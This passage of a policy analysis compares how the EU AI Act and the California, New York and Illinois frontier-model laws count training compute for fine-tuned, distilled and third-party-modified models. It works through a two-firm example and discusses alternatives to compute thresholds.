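The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. Its provider, the company that puts it on the market, must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The provider can argue that its model should not be classified as posing systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it.

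The Commission treats everything the provider does after the start of pretraining as part of the same model, so the compute used for later fine-tuning adds to the total. The total also includes the compute used to generate private training data, including samples the provider throws away. The compute used to train a teacher model doesn't count, so a company that distils a very large model counts only the compute used to train the student and produce the teacher's answers.

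When a different company modifies the model, the Commission regards that company as a new provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models. A company that passes the threshold by modifying a systemic-risk model also takes on the systemic-risk duties, though it only has to document its own changes.

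The Commission reasons that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. The original provider's risk assessment therefore has to cover smaller modifications. This is the rule's weak point, because most enhancements need far less compute than the threshold. A third of the compute used to pretrain s1's base model would have been enough to repeat s1's final training run more than 100,000 times.

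The Commission acknowledges that few modifications reach the one-third threshold today and describes the rule as forward-looking. Composer 2.5, which took more compute to modify than to pretrain, would easily exceed the threshold. Epoch estimates that the original Kimi K2.5 used less than 10²⁵ FLOP and that the combined total for Composer 2.5 is about 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

It is unclear how strictly the one-third figure applies. The guidelines call it indicative, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes it more firmly, as the specific circumstance in which a modifier becomes a provider. A modification that used little compute but greatly increased a model's capabilities would meet the underlying test despite falling below the one-third figure. The guidelines aren't binding, so only the EU's Court of Justice could settle such a case authoritatively.

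### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets its compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations. This count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. A developer therefore can't stay under the threshold by splitting its training into stages.

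The duties fall on a "frontier developer", defined as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much compute to train the model. This seems to leave a gap when two companies share the work. Suppose one trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and another adds 2 × 10²⁵. The finished model passes the 10²⁶ threshold and counts as a frontier model, but on the plainest reading neither company is a frontier developer, because neither used that much compute itself. A court might read the definition differently, because the compute total in the definition includes the original training run.

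Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report before releasing a new or "substantially modified" frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the developer decides whether a modification is substantial enough to require new disclosures, so the developer largely sets that test itself.

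An early New York State Senate bill covered any model distilled from a frontier model. The version the governor signed in December 2025 covered distilled models only if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). At the chip speed and price assumed earlier, $5 million buys about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, about a fortieth of the 10²⁶ threshold.

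*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed an amendment on March 27, 2026, which replaced the earlier text, including that clause. The final version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, adopts California's definitions and doesn't mention distillation. From January 1, 2027, a distilled model will count only if its own training exceeds 10²⁶ operations.

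The final Act also has no special rule for models that outsiders have modified. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes a December 2025 memo in which the governor wrote that a developer could describe the limits of its knowledge when reporting an incident with such a model. The governor assumed that the original developer might still file the report.

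Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, counts later fine-tuning in the same way as the other two states' laws. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the law's thresholds "materially identical" to theirs. The main addition is a yearly independent audit of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier state bill, SB 1047, would instead have set a separate compute threshold for fine-tuning. A modified version of a covered model would itself have been covered if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

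### One model under four laws

Suppose Firm A trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and offers it in the EU and all three states. Firm B fine-tunes it with 1% of that compute, or 3 × 10²³ FLOP, adds a new scaffold and sells the result in the same places. The total training compute is 3.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The scaffold adds nothing to this total because it involves no training.

| Law | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
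| EU AI Act | All duties for a model with systemic risk | None as a model provider, but possibly some as the provider of an AI system |
| California SB 53 | None for this model | None |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | None for this model | None |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | None for this model | None |

In the EU, Firm B would have to use 10²⁵ FLOP, about 33 times what it used, before the one-third rule made it a model provider. If it couldn't find out or estimate Firm A's compute, the threshold would fall to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still 11 times what it used. Selling a complete product may make Firm B the provider of an AI system, with duties that depend on what the product is for. Firm A has to keep assessing its model's risks, but may know nothing about Firm B's scaffold. If Firm B did the fine-tuning through Firm A's servers, the Commission might regard Firm A as the modifier, since Firm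 A controls the weights.

In the three states, neither firm's revenue matters, because the $500 million test applies only to developers already above the compute threshold. If Firm B's changes had a combined CEG of 5 on cybersecurity tasks, the product would perform those tasks as well as an unmodified model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but no state duty would apply. Even if Firm A had trained the original model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, only Firm A would clearly be a frontier developer.

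### Whether compute is good enough as a first filter

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that thresholds of this kind are shortsighted and likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Small models now outperform much larger old ones, and methods such as tool use and chain of thought improve a model without being counted in its training compute. Hooker prefers thresholds that are adjusted as the field changes and that combine compute with other measures of risk.

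Heim and Koessler (2024) defend a narrower use of thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They accept that compute is a crude measure, but argue that it is the best available for deciding which models to examine further. Compute tends to rise with capability, developers can estimate it before training, and a high threshold exempts companies with small budgets. They think models that exceed the threshold should undergo further scrutiny, such as capability tests, and that the results should help determine what protection each model needs.

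The two papers disagree less than they seem to, since Heim and Koessler want compute to serve as a first filter, not to settle how dangerous a model is. But later tests can clear only a harmless model that exceeds the threshold, and nobody has to test a dangerous model that falls below it. Their defence of compute thresholds therefore fits the EU better than the American states, because the Commission can designate a model below its threshold, while the three state laws include no such power.

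From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions in SB 53. It must consider whether developers can tell early that the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check it. These criteria favour compute thresholds over most alternatives. The law also states that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and require further legislation.

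### What could supplement the threshold

Capability tests address the problem most directly, because they measure what Firm B's product can do regardless of how much compute went into it. The AI Act already allows the Commission to add benchmarks to its criteria. The main objection is that results depend on how well the tester draws out the model's capabilities. A developer trying to stay below a capability threshold could test with a weak scaffold or a small token budget, and even an honest developer might miss a better method. Developers also can't use a test to find out before training whether a law will apply. Testing every modified model would be a heavy burden on small firms, so regulators would still need a less burdensome way to choose which ones to test.

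Company size is much easier to check. A law could cover every AI developer above a certain revenue or research budget, however much compute its models used, so large companies couldn't avoid it by training more efficiently. The objection is that a small company can also build something dangerous, especially by modifying published weights. The states' existing revenue test doesn't solve this, because it applies in addition to the compute threshold, so it only narrows the law's reach. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53, the state's legislature raised the proposed revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluded models below the compute threshold to address opposition.

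Duties at deployment would fall on whoever offers the finished system, including its tools and scaffold. In the example, that is Firm B, which knows most about the product and its users. But these duties would come too late for risks that arise before release, such as theft of the weights or dangerous use inside the company. The state laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so they need separate rules on internal use. Deployment duties also would not cover people who download a model and build a scaffold for their own use.

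Repeated evaluation would catch gains that nobody knew about at release. The EU already requires providers to assess systemic risk throughout a model's life, which could include retesting an old model with new scaffolds. The audits in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its text before final passage, are less useful for this purpose because auditors must check whether a developer has complied with the law but don't have to test the model again. The biggest problem is what to do after a bad result. The Commission can order a provider to recall a model from the market, but a recall can't remove the copies people have already downloaded.
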